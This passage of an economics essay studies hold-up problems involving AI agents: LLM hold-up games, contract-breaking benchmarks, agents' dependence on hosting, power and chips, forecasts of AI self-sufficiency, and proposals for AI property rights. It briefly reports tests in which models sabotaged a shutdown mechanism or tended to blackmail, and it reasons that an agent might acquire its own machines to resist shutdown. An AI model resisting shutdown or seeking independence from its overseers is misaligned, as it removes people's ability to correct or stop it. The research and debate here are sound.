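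The researchers also tried prices at which adapting the unit would win the sale but lose money, such as spending 30 to sell for 21. Sol sellers refused to sign these contracts, so only nine games, all with Opus sellers, reached the decision about whether to adapt. The seller chose not to adapt in all nine. Together, the results suggest that the agents based their choices on the payoffs they faced.

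The new results also show how a firm option can fail. When the option price was 10, nobody adapted the unit, even though doing so would have cost less than 10 and added 28 to its value. The option protects the investment only if its price is above both the seller's cost and the value of the plain unit, but below the value of the adapted one.

A last test made the buyer the investor and let either side set the price. The other side was a simple pricing program that took as much as it could. In one scenario, a film studio's agent could prepare its soundstage for a supplier's motion-capture equipment at one of four levels (amounts in thousands of dollars):

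| Level | Value to the studio | Cost | Studio's profit if the program sets the price | Studio's profit if the agent sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 79.5 |
| 1 | 145 | 15 | –14.5 | 129.5 |
| 2 | 167.5 | 30 | –29.5 | 137 |
| 3 | 172.5 | 45 | –44.5 | 127 |

If the program sets the price, it leaves the studio only 0.5 before the cost of the work, so the agent should do no work. If the agent sets the price, it can pay 0.5 and should choose level 2. Opus and Sol chose the best level in all 768 of their decisions, so they were willing to invest when they could keep the return.

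Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also avoided investing when the program set the price. But when they set it themselves, Haiku lost an average of 32 and Luna 89 out of a possible profit of 137, mostly by offering far more than the program required. The losses fell to 5 and 37 once the prompt explained what the program would accept, so much of the overpayment came from poor judgement rather than generosity.

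### What one-off games leave out

The human pairs also played only once, so the lack of repetition cannot by itself explain why people invested and the agents did not. People may bring habits into the laboratory from ordinary life, where they often meet a partner again. The agents' prompts stated that the two companies would never meet again.

If the game were repeated, the same careful calculation might lead agents to invest. Suppose the game has no known end and the buyer informally promises to pay 9 for each adapted unit. The buyer gains 13 a round if it keeps its promise. If it cheats, it gains 22 once and then at most 10 a round, because the seller will supply only plain units from then on. Keeping the promise is better if the buyer values money in the next round at least 75 per cent as much as money now.

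The buyer would never keep an informal promise to pay 15, however patient it was, because it would gain 7 a round from adapted units at that price, less than the 10 it could get from plain units for free. Repeated trade between agents might therefore replace a firm option, but only at a lower price. Yao and colleagues suggest that renegotiable contracts could regain a role in repeated relationships or where reputation matters. A related benchmark, *CoopEval* (2026), tests repeated play and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation between language models in social dilemmas. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

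The agents in the hold-up games also could not send messages. Each saw the other's moves but not its reasons, so no buyer could promise anything. They played only against other agents or a program, not people. The Stockholm results give some idea of how an agent that expects to be held up, and so doesn't invest, would do against people. The average investor there lost 13 kronor when nobody could send a message, so the agent would have been right to keep its money, but it would have missed a profit when buyers could send one, because the average investor then made 9 kronor.

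### Contracts that agents choose, write and break

Agents that expect others to exploit any opening should prefer enforceable contracts. Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Wu found this preference in language models in a 2025 study, as summarised by Yao and colleagues. Human employers in a contracting game often offered bonuses that depended on trust, while language models in the same role chose incentive contracts they could enforce. Models built for step-by-step reasoning relied on enforceable contracts even more.

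In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents write such contracts. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. They can promise to pay for some of each other's steps, but in the basic version either can break the promise later, so a player who helps first takes a risk much like an investor's.

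On some boards, only one player can finish without help. By giving up 5 points to cover a single step, this stronger player can raise the weaker player's score from 0 to 75. The agents still did poorly on these boards. One kind of contract gave the stronger player a reason to help by letting the weaker player commit to handing over up to 20 points after finishing. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts negotiated by the agents and enforced by the game could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. The six models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were considerably older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

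Language model agents often break their contracts when there is no enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a catering contract in ordinary English, then carried it out over several weeks while prices changed and some food spoiled or went missing. Against partners who kept to the contract, the agents broke it in 16 to 90 per cent of runs. They still broke contracts when the terms became easier to meet. Direct instructions or incentives to comply reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents then earned significantly less.

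The contracts were often poor. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides. Unless prompted, the agents also failed to add clauses for what should happen if something went wrong. An agent can draft such a clause almost for free, so drafting costs are evidently not the only reason contracts have gaps.

The firm option in the hold-up games worked every time because the rules made a second offer impossible. Real companies would have to find their own way to rule one out. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose a way for software to do something similar for inventors, who often have to reveal an idea before anyone will pay for it. In their model, an agent for each side examines the idea inside secure hardware, which releases both the idea and the payment if the agents agree and deletes everything if they do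 not. The protection holds only while the idea is worth less than the hardware's operators would risk by breaking in. It also depends on being able to withhold the idea if no one pays, so it would not help a vendor recover the $8,000 it has already spent rebuilding a treatment unit for one aquarium.

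## Whether AI agents would be exposed to hold-up

An agent that owns nothing has no quasi-rent for a supplier to take. In the hold-up games, an agent that made a bad deal lost its company's money. Companies and people would also bear the loss if a supplier pressured the agents they use today.

### Hold-up among the people around an agent

Zhang and Xu (2026) apply the theory of hold-up to AI agents in *Delegation Rights*. In one of their examples, a shopper lets an agent use her account at an online shop to compare products and place orders. She spends time telling the agent what she wants, and the agent's provider spends money making it work with that shop's website. The shop can then demand a share of the gains by threatening to block the agent.

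Zhang and Xu assume that the three parties divide the gains according to the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it would add by joining the others, across every order in which the three could join. Suppose the agent creates gains of 90, before the cost of adapting it. If the shop can block the agent, nobody gains unless all three agree, so each receives 30. Now suppose the law protects the shopper's right to use an agent, and that she and the provider could gain 60 without the shop's cooperation. The shop would then receive 10, and the shopper and the provider 40 each. If adapting the agent cost the provider 35, it would adapt the agent only if the shopper had that right.

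An unlimited right also has a drawback, because the provider does not bear all the harm a careless agent might do, for instance by exposing other people's private messages. Zhang and Xu suggest that platforms should have to admit agents that meet a safety standard but be free to block the rest. Their simulations use assumed numbers, so they illustrate the argument but do not measure how much investment platforms discourage.

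*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) is about firms that sell specialised AI software for work such as accounting or law. Open protocols make it easy to connect this software to a general-purpose agent, but the company that runs the agent still decides which tools the agent tries first and can build its own version of a popular one. A supplier that has tuned its product to one company's agent has more to lose from these decisions, so Hydari and Muzaffar advise suppliers not to depend on a single agent platform.

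In both articles, the parties exposed to hold-up are people and firms. No published work appears to treat the agent itself as the exposed party.

### An agent with something to lose

An agent with its own resources and aims could be exposed to hold-up in its owner's place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as it can. It needs computing power, which people own, and might offer useful work in exchange, such as inventing a vaccine.

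Suppose this AI spends a month of computing time rewriting its software for one provider's chips, and the provider then doubles its price. The AI will find fewer primes than if it had never rewritten the software. This is ordinary hold-up, with the loss measured in primes instead of dollars.

How much a provider can raise its price depends on how much it would cost the AI to switch to a rival. Suppose the AI pays $1,000 a day, a rival would charge the same, and switching would cost $30,000. If the AI needs the service for another 300 days, it should switch once the price rises by more than $100 a day. If switching cost only $300, it should switch once the price rises by more than $1 a day.

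### What an agent would depend on

The danger differs from one human-run service to another. This table gives a rough judgement of each, for an agent that pays its own bills:

| Service | Who has made specific investments | Other suppliers | What switching takes | Who suffers first if supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The customer, in software that fits one provider | Several, but a few large ones dominate | Moving data and rewriting software | The agent, at once |
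| Power | The utility, in lines and plants, and the data centre's owner | Usually one local network, or a private generator | Years of building | The data centre, once its backup power runs out |
| Chips and repair | The chip maker, in factories, and the customer, in designs | Very few for advanced chips | Redesigning the chip | Companies that want to expand |
| Payments and legal identity | The agent, in money and a record under someone else's name | Many, but all under similar laws | The account holder's consent | The agent |
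| Physical work | Workers, in training | Many for simple jobs, few for specialised ones | Time to train someone else | Whoever needs the next repair |

AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Microsoft each receive 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud services, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025), although Hydari and Muzaffar treat computing power as something anyone can rent. Google has only 5 to 10 per cent, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch provider in a year. Some customers may be content, but Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, also blames fees for moving data out and systems that do not work well together, in its *Actions on cloud and business software*. AWS and Microsoft have since made it free for more British customers to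 move their data when they switch, as The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports.

Some AI work is easier to move between providers. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* notes that a developer can often run a chatbot or coding assistant on any of several models with similar results, whereas custom chips and fine-tuned models tie a customer to one provider. An agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could move to any host with enough chips, while one built on a closed model can run only where the model's developer allows it. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that open-weight models are approaching the quality of closed ones.

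A company can switch to another model and carry on, but an agent whose aims come from its model could, by switching, hand its resources to a successor with different aims. Such an agent may therefore depend much more on its developer than a company using the same model does.

### Electricity and data centres

A data centre usually has only one local electricity network, which could leave it badly exposed to hold-up. But American regulators control what most utilities charge, and lately they have worried about the opposite danger, that a utility may build power lines and plants for a data centre that then closes or uses less electricity than expected. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) warns of stranded assets, meaning equipment that no longer earns back its cost, if AI companies fail to make a profit or need less power.

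Utilities have responded with special terms for very large customers. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026) counted 65 such tariffs and service rules at 57 utilities in 33 states. The center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* describes a model tariff that Pennsylvania's regulator proposed in November 2025. Customers would sign for at least five years and pay for at least 80 per cent of their contracted capacity, so a data centre that contracted for 100 megawatts and used only 30 would pay for 80.

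Pennsylvania's customers would also have to provide financial security for network upgrades, similar to the deposits discussed earlier. NARUC, the association of American utility regulators, reports that many state regulators have approved similar protections. The law firm White & Case describes federal orders that require large customers to make secured minimum payments towards the cost of the grid. Utilities would have little need for such terms if only their customers were at risk.

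Owners of data centres can also be exposed to hold-up by their tenants, which is one reason CoreWeave requires long contracts. Suppose a building designed for AI earns $50 million a year from an AI company, after running costs, and would earn $15 million from ordinary computing customers. If no other AI company wants the space when the lease ends, the tenant can push the owner's income down by almost $35 million a year. An agent that rents computing power by the hour has made no comparable commitment.

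### Chips, repair and physical work

AI companies have few choices when they buy semiconductors (Axios, *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, 2026), and many rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A customer becomes exposed to hold-up, rather than just scarcity, if it designs a chip for one manufacturer's process and would have to redesign it to switch to another. The manufacturer has spent far more on its factory, but can usually fill it with other customers' chips.

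If chip making stopped tomorrow, the chips already in use would keep working. Companies that wanted to expand would suffer first, and an existing agent would be affected only as its machines wore out. The agent would have much longer to find another solution than a newspaper whose printer demands more money tonight.

The knowledge of the people who make chips may be harder to replace than their equipment. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, debate when AI systems could keep themselves running. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, for much the same reason that the light-bulb machine in Hungary failed for a year. Cotra replies that companies will train AI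 on this work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could also learn it by trial and error. Until AI systems can do this work, an agent that bought a chip factory would still depend on its staff.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people AI systems would need for physical work once robots did most of it. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough, while Lee expects millions or more because jobs such as mining and replacing fibre-optic cables are scattered around the world.

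Workers' bargaining power depends partly on how many of them are still needed. Millions of workers would compete with one another for jobs, and few could halt production by leaving. A few thousand specialists could act together more easily, as the Fisher brothers did, so automation might strengthen the remaining workers until it replaced them too. But the remaining workers might not be specialists. Cotra and Lee also discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. Almost anyone could do this job, so these workers would have little power even if there were only a thousand of them, unless others refused to replace them.

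### Agents cannot sue

An agent with its own money would probably be most vulnerable because of its legal position. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that firms have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that no equivalent system exists for AI agents. They see two ways to fill this gap. A registered person or company could be legally responsible for everything an agent does, or an agent could become a legal person with assets that a court can seize.

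Salib and Goldstein explain that an AI agent cannot currently make an enforceable contract. A customer can refuse to pay it without penalty. The agent's owner can take whatever it earns, break any promise to share the proceeds, and threaten to delete it if it disobeys.

An AI agent can lose more than it would through hold-up. If an agent earns $10,000 by translating documents and keeps the money in a person's bank account, that person can take all of it. Publisher B could take only part of what the press earned, because the press owner could move the press elsewhere. The agent has no such outside option, so it can lose money that it never invested in the relationship.

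People lose from this too. Salib and Goldstein describe a one-time sale that no court will enforce as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does, but a side that cheats while the other performs gets 5. Because each side can expect the other to cheat, neither has a reason to begin the trade.

An agent can also cheat a human supplier, who may find nobody to sue and no assets to seize. Reputation may not help much either, since agents might be able to erase or falsify records of their conduct, as Hadfield and Koh warn. A careful supplier would therefore ask for payment in advance, but then the agent would have to trust the supplier to deliver.

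### Pressure from governments

Competition protects a customer only if suppliers act separately. If one hosting company raises its price, an agent can look for another. But a government could tax every agent in the country or forbid every company from serving them.

Salib and Goldstein accept that a government might tax AI systems so heavily that owning property would mean little to them. But foreign companies, like AI systems, cannot vote, and few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would destroy the trade that makes them worth taxing. Salib and Goldstein cite an exception, the Portuguese Inquisition, which could seize all of a merchant's assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese because they could not recover their loans from a debtor in prison.

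Authorities might also cut off an agent for reasons unrelated to money. If an agent had broken into a hospital's computers, a government could order every host to switch it off, and no payment would change that. Like Anthropic's refusal to supply Windsurf, this would be a loss of supply but not hold-up. An agent that wanted to keep running might still seek its own machines and power to guard against such a shutdown. Better contracts with suppliers would not remove that motive, because it does not depend on specific investments.

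### If suppliers expect to be replaced

The prospect of future business deters suppliers from exploiting a buyer's dependence only if they expect the buyer to keep needing them. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will be able to survive without people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

In the earlier example of a relationship with no expected end, the supplier kept its word unless it could gain more than 90 by cheating. Suppose each period is a year and the relationship has the same chance of ending in each one. That threshold falls to about 79 if the relationship has an even chance of ending within 50 years, and to about 52 if it has an even chance of ending within ten.

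A supplier that raises its price may also be replaced sooner. Suppose a repair firm earns 10 a year and would keep its contract for ten years. If it raised its price enough to double its earnings, the customer would replace it with robots after four years. Ignoring interest, the firm would earn 80 instead of 100, so it should not raise its price. But if the customer were going to switch to robots in ten years whatever the firm charged, the firm would do better to raise its price and earn 20 a year.

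Workers may respond by investing less. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when people and firms stop developing skills that they expect AI to replace. An electrician might decide not to spend two years learning to maintain one company's cooling system, even if nobody threatens to cut the wage later. With fewer skilled electricians, the company would have more reason to automate the work, so expecting automation would help bring it about.

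### What would limit the pressure

Suppliers have less power to impose worse terms on customers when they have to compete for them. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that competition will probably push the price of running a model towards the cost of producing its output. But it expects AI companies to respond by making it harder for customers to switch, for example by building their products deep into a customer's business. Customers who get low prices at the start may therefore be more exposed to hold-up later.

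Agents could also make contracts cheaper. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that an agent can combine services from several suppliers at much lower cost than a human buyer could, which makes it easier to avoid relying on any one of them. Hadfield and Koh add that agents may make large firms cheaper to run, because they can share information almost instantly and designers can train them not to shirk. As with Coase's telephone, whether firms make more or less for themselves depends on whether the cost of contracting or the cost of running a firm falls further.

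Two AI agents may be able to make commitments to each other that people cannot. Hadfield and Koh describe programs that read each other's source code before they act. Each program can commit to cooperating on the condition that the other's code shows it will cooperate too, which can prevent cheating even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. This would not help an agent deal with an electricity company run by human managers, who have no source code for it to read.

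Informal agreements usually depend on payments such as bonuses, so they may be harder for agents. Companies often train an agent for a narrow goal, such as serving as many customers as possible. Hadfield and Koh ask what could play the role of money for such an agent, since a bonus would not motivate it.

An agent may also have no wish to be independent. If its only aim is to finish a report by Friday, it has no reason to care about next year's electricity price. The agents that Yao and colleagues tested avoided investments that a partner could exploit, but they were protecting a company's profit. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which one model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and another tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. But they also cite research that questions whether language models have stable preferences.

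### How less dependent agents could spread anyway

Agents could come to rely less on people even if nobody feared hold-up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push companies to replace people with AI, and that companies that resist will lose out. An agent that needs a technician twice a year might spread faster than one that needs a technician every week, because it is cheaper to run and stops less often.

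Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose influence. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. Workers can strike effectively, for example, only because their employers need them. The dependence that exposes an AI system to hold-up also gives its suppliers influence, which they would lose as the system came to need them less.

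Selection works in this way only if agents differ in how much they depend on people, copies inherit the difference, and independence helps an agent spread. Suppose there are 1,000 copies each of two designs. The design that relies on people grows by 20 per cent a year, and the self-sufficient design by 30 per cent. After ten years, the self-sufficient design makes up 69 per cent of the total. But if supplying itself slows this design's growth to 10 per cent a year, its share falls to about 30 per cent.

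Selection therefore favours whatever grows fastest, which may be an agent that buys most of what it needs from specialists, just as most people buy their food because that is cheaper than growing it. But the specialists could also be AI systems, so people are not guaranteed a role. An agent that bought its electricity from one automated company and its repairs from another would no longer need people, though those companies could still hold it up.

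People can also influence which agents spread. Companies choose which ones to copy, and their customers or governments may insist on agents that are easy to switch off. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken this resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. The criticism applies more to robots than to software, where progress has been very fast. If robots remain too fragile to replace a cable or repair one another, there will be no self-sufficient design for competition to favour.

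## Whether self-supply would pay, and what suppliers could do

Suppose that an outside firm repairs a data centre's cooling system, and has raised its price since the customer came to rely on it. The customer might be a company, or an AI agent with money of its own. It could respond in four ways:

| What the customer does | What it gains | Does it still need people? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the repair firm | It can settle disputes by giving orders | Yes, the same technicians |
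| Hires the technicians | It stops paying the firm's margin | Yes, and they can resign or ask for more pay |
| Adds a second repair firm | It can move work if one firm raises its price | Yes, at both firms |
| Automates the repairs | It can manage without technicians | No, if machines can also maintain the machines |

Buying the firm, hiring its staff or adding a rival may get the customer a better price, but people still do the repairs and can still press for more, as the Fisher brothers did while employed by GM.

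Unlike a merger, automation can copy skills that nobody can own. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can put only part of what they know into words, whereas a firm can copy data and improvements from one AI agent to all its others. A technician who can hear that a pump is about to fail may need years to teach an apprentice to do so. If an agent learns to recognise the sound, its owner can install copies of the agent in a hundred data centres the same day.

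The customer first has to acquire the skill. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that developers already train robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. A technician who sells such recordings may be helping to automate her own job. If she alone has the skill, she can ask for much of what the customer would save. But if a thousand technicians have it, each knows that refusing won't save her job if another accepts. They would have to bargain together to get much more than ordinary pay for the recordings.

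### A rule for deciding

An illustrative rule shows which facts matter. Suppose the supplier charges *h* per period above its own costs. The customer could instead spend *F* now and supply itself after *T* periods, at a running cost *k* higher than the supplier's. From then on it would save *h* − *k* each period. As before, δ is the value today of receiving 1 a period from now. Self-supply pays if:

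δᵀ(*h* − *k*)/(1 − δ) > *F*

Take *F* = 100, *h* = 12, *k* = 4 and δ = 0.95. If the machines worked immediately, the customer would save 8 a period. That saving is worth 160 today, which is more than *F*, so the customer should build them. If the machines took ten periods to start working, the saving would be worth only about 96 today, which is less than *F*, so the customer should keep paying the supplier.

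The supplier can use the rule to work out how much it can charge. If the machines would work at once, a margin of 9 leaves the customer a possible saving of 5 a period, worth exactly the 100 it would have to spend. Any margin below 9 keeps the customer. The limit is higher if the machines take longer:

| Periods until the machines work | Margin at which the customer would start to gain by leaving |
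|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 17.9 |
| 50 | 69.0 |

The customer saves as much by avoiding a monopolist's margin as by avoiding a hold-up, so its decision to automate does not show which one it faced.

The machines may also fail. If they have a 60 per cent chance of working, the expected saving falls from 160 to 96 even without a delay, and the customer should not build them.

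The supplier can raise its price while the customer is building its own machines. If they take five periods to build, the saving is worth about 124 today. But the supplier no longer has future business with this customer to protect, so it might raise its margin from 12 to 18 until the machines are finished. That would cost the customer about 27, enough to make building unprofitable. The customer should agree on a fixed price for those five periods before it starts building.

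By the time the machines work, the customer has already spent the 100, so the supplier can win the work back only by accepting a margin below 4. The customer then saves at least as much as it would by running its machines. Some technicians might keep their jobs this way, but on much worse terms.

### How copying and cheaper machines change the answer

Suppose 80 of the 100 goes to teaching an agent to do the repairs and 20 to the machines at one site. A company with ten data centres can teach one agent and copy it, so each site costs 28 instead of 100. If the machines work immediately, the company gains by leaving the supplier when the supplier's margin exceeds 5.4 per site. Training ten teams of technicians would save much less, because each team has to learn for itself.

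Running costs may fall too. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents produce data as they work, and their owner uses the data to improve them. A customer that starts with *k* at 4 might find after a few years that its machines cost no more to run than the supplier's staff.

If machines become cheaper than people, *k* turns negative. With *k* at −6, the customer saves 6 a period even if the supplier charges no margin. That saving is worth 120, so the customer should automate even though nobody has held it up. The supplier has no margin left to cut, so the technicians could keep the work only by accepting a pay cut of more than 1 a period, and they would need further cuts if machines kept getting cheaper.

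### How soon machines could do the work

Replacing one repair firm is a small step compared with creating what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and physical equipment that could keep making more copies of themselves if every person died. They would need to mine quartz, turn it into chips, build power stations and other buildings, and find substitutes when materials ran short. Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

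If each period in the rule is a year, suppliers could charge a margin of about 12 when customers have to wait ten years, roughly Cotra's forecast, and 69 when they have to wait 50, Lee's forecast. The comparison is rough, because a customer can automate one service long before AI systems can do everything. Still, suppliers' power today depends partly on forecasts of when robots could do their work.

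Cotra and Lee disagree largely about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Companies already make thousands of robot bodies, so Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, and that they break down too often. He once expected Starship's small delivery robots to be everywhere soon, because they already worked well. Six years later they were still uncommon, although he knows of no major hardware breakthrough that they needed. Lee would allow another 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to the 100 million or more robots that could replace people.

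Binder, who investigates AI risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is more optimistic about the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. The company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500.

Lee's objection matters more than these prices suggest. If the robot's elbow wore out every week and each repair cost $5,000, the robot would save almost nothing. In the rule, the customer pays the robot's price once, as part of *F*, but pays for repairs, which are part of *k*, for as long as it uses robots. People could therefore keep their jobs for a long time if robots were cheap to buy but expensive to repair.

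Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines, and to hire people for the rest. Binder thinks such gaps would delay growth less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. But they would have to learn the task and live near it, which is harder if the work is in a remote mine. The calculation also leaves out how much pay they would demand. If all other production depended on that one task, the people doing it could demand high pay if they bargained together, and customers would have a strong reason to automate it next.

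Chip factories are a harder case. Lee doubts that replacing their staff would be hugely profitable, because a factory might not make chips much faster without them. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, since TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. She also suggests that AI companies could integrate vertically into any part of the supply chain that was slow to automate. They would be trying to relieve a shortage, so this could happen even if TSMC never used its customers' dependence against them.

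### How fast an industry without workers could grow

Binder also estimates how fast production could grow if it needed no people. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested its output in making more machines, physical output could double roughly every year. With construction time included, it would still double in well under two years.

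These figures assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, already exists, so they do not help to predict when it will arrive. The first doubling would also be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few machines for making them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity about four. In the rule, *T* would therefore be several years even after AI had learned to do the work.

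*F* would rise as well. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise prices at first and might even bring more people into factories. Some human suppliers might therefore have the most bargaining power while their customers were building the machines to replace them.

In Forethought's interview *how fast is post agi growth*, Binder stands by a doubling time of about a year even under heavy regulation. A reader commenting on a similar forecast, *the industrial explosion*, objects that energy limits the growth of factories that run on solar panels. If the panels took two years to generate the energy needed to build a second factory and its panels, output could not double faster than every two years. Binder's figure for an economy without fossil fuels is closer to two years than to one, so the energy limit may affect the speed of growth more than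 the outcome.

### Charging less to keep the customer

A supplier that knew the customer's costs could charge just under the limit in the rule, but in practice suppliers have to guess. Suppose a supplier thinks the limit is equally likely to be 9 or 12. If it charges just under 9, it keeps the customer for certain. If it charges just under 12, it has an even chance of losing the customer and can expect only about 6 a period, so it should charge the lower price.

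Charging less is harder when a customer has several suppliers. Suppose three firms provide power, security and repairs, each with a margin of 4, and the customer could replace all three at once for 100. If the machines would work immediately, the total margin of 12 is too high to keep the customer. Any one firm could keep the customer for all three by cutting its margin to just under 1. But that firm would bear the whole cost, and the other two might raise their margins again. As with the double markup, each firm ignores how its price affects the others.

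Competition among suppliers keeps margins down even if no supplier voluntarily limits its prices, so the customer has less reason to automate. People as a group might therefore keep work for longer by competing than by using their full bargaining power, though they would earn less in the meantime. Competition no longer protects their work once machines can do it for less than a supplier that charges no margin.

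### Deposits and shares

The two sides could also exchange hostages, such as deposits. Suppose the customer forfeits 70 if it automates the work, and the supplier forfeits a similar sum if it raises its price. Automating at once would then cost the customer 170 and save it only 160, so the supplier could train technicians for this customer with less fear of losing the business. But if *k* later fell from 4 to −6, automating would save 360, and the customer would forfeit its deposit and automate.

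Shared ownership returns part of any overpayment to the customer, as GM's stake in Fisher Body did. If our customer owned 60 per cent of its supplier, a margin of 12 would cost it only 4.8. Automating the work would then save 0.8 a period, worth 16, so the customer would stay with the supplier. But it would first have had to buy the shares, at a price that reflected the supplier's expected profits.

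Technicians could instead own shares in the company that automates their jobs. They would lose their wages but receive part of the profit as income after that, so they would have less reason to withhold what they know. The shares would protect them only as long as courts, and whoever controls the machines, respect their property.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

An agent that cannot sign a binding contract cannot use most of these arrangements. Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, rights that corporations already have.

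Contract rights would change the incentives in the one-time sale, where a side that cheated got 5 and a side that performed alongside an honest partner got 3. If a court made the cheat pay what it owed and both sides bore the costs of the lawsuit, each would end up with 2, so both would do better to perform and get 3. An AI could hold an electricity company to an agreed price, and the company could collect an unpaid bill from the AI.

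Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with preventing violence. In their model, people and AIs can each try to seize everything. A side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But if both sides can trade safely, each gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than 5,000, so each does better by keeping its trading partner.

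The model treats money later as worth the same as money now. Salib and Goldstein suggest that allowing for the difference would only mean that more exchanges were needed. But if δ, the present value of one unit of money received at the next exchange, is 0.95, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 60 today. For the series to be worth 5,000, δ must be above 0.9994. This condition is easier to meet when exchanges are frequent. With one exchange a day, it only requires valuing money in a year's time at about 80 per cent of money now.

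Even then, trade does not guarantee peace in the model. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while people could still force AIs to work for them. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, so it would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that trade can reduce conflict between groups of people, but it did not test a case where one group was about to automate the other's work.

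They have less faith in a mere promise to treat AIs well, for example by not deleting them. Whatever AIs gained from such a promise, people would lose, so AIs would expect people to break it eventually. A promise of low prices has the same weakness, because it costs the supplier exactly what it gives the customer. The supplier will keep such a promise if a court can enforce it, or if breaking it would drive the customer away. Contract rights would help AIs enforce promises in court, but an AI with a contract could still face hold-up over anything the contract left out, just as a company can.

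### Objections to giving AIs rights

An AI that can own property can save money to replace its suppliers. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a more serious risk, that an AI might use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade with people or fear conflict with them. They would attach duties to AIs' rights, such as a duty not to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Fines could enforce these duties only if AIs had property to lose.

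Salib and Goldstein also suggest forbidding AIs to get better at certain tasks that people still do best, which would in effect keep *k* high by law. They acknowledge that people would then gain less from trading with AIs. A government would also have to enforce the ban while other countries profited from breaking it. Binder thinks such restraint would be very hard to maintain, because a country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

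AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, discusses who would pay to create an AI that owned its own earnings. The developer would be in much the same position as the owner of the printing press. Suppose training costs $100 million and the AI will earn $160 million. If the two bargain after training and split the earnings equally, the developer gets $80 million and loses $20 million. They cannot sign a contract beforehand, because the AI does not exist until the developer has spent the money. A law could give developers a fixed share of earnings, but too large a share would leave the AI with little reason to value its rights.

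In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues that if AIs had the right to demand wages, companies would have more commercial reason to align them, meaning to make them want what their developers want. An AI that shared its developer's aims might not bargain hard. But alignment would solve the developer's problem only if companies knew how to do it reliably, in which case there would be less need for rights to prevent a conflict.

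### Whether people would still have something to sell

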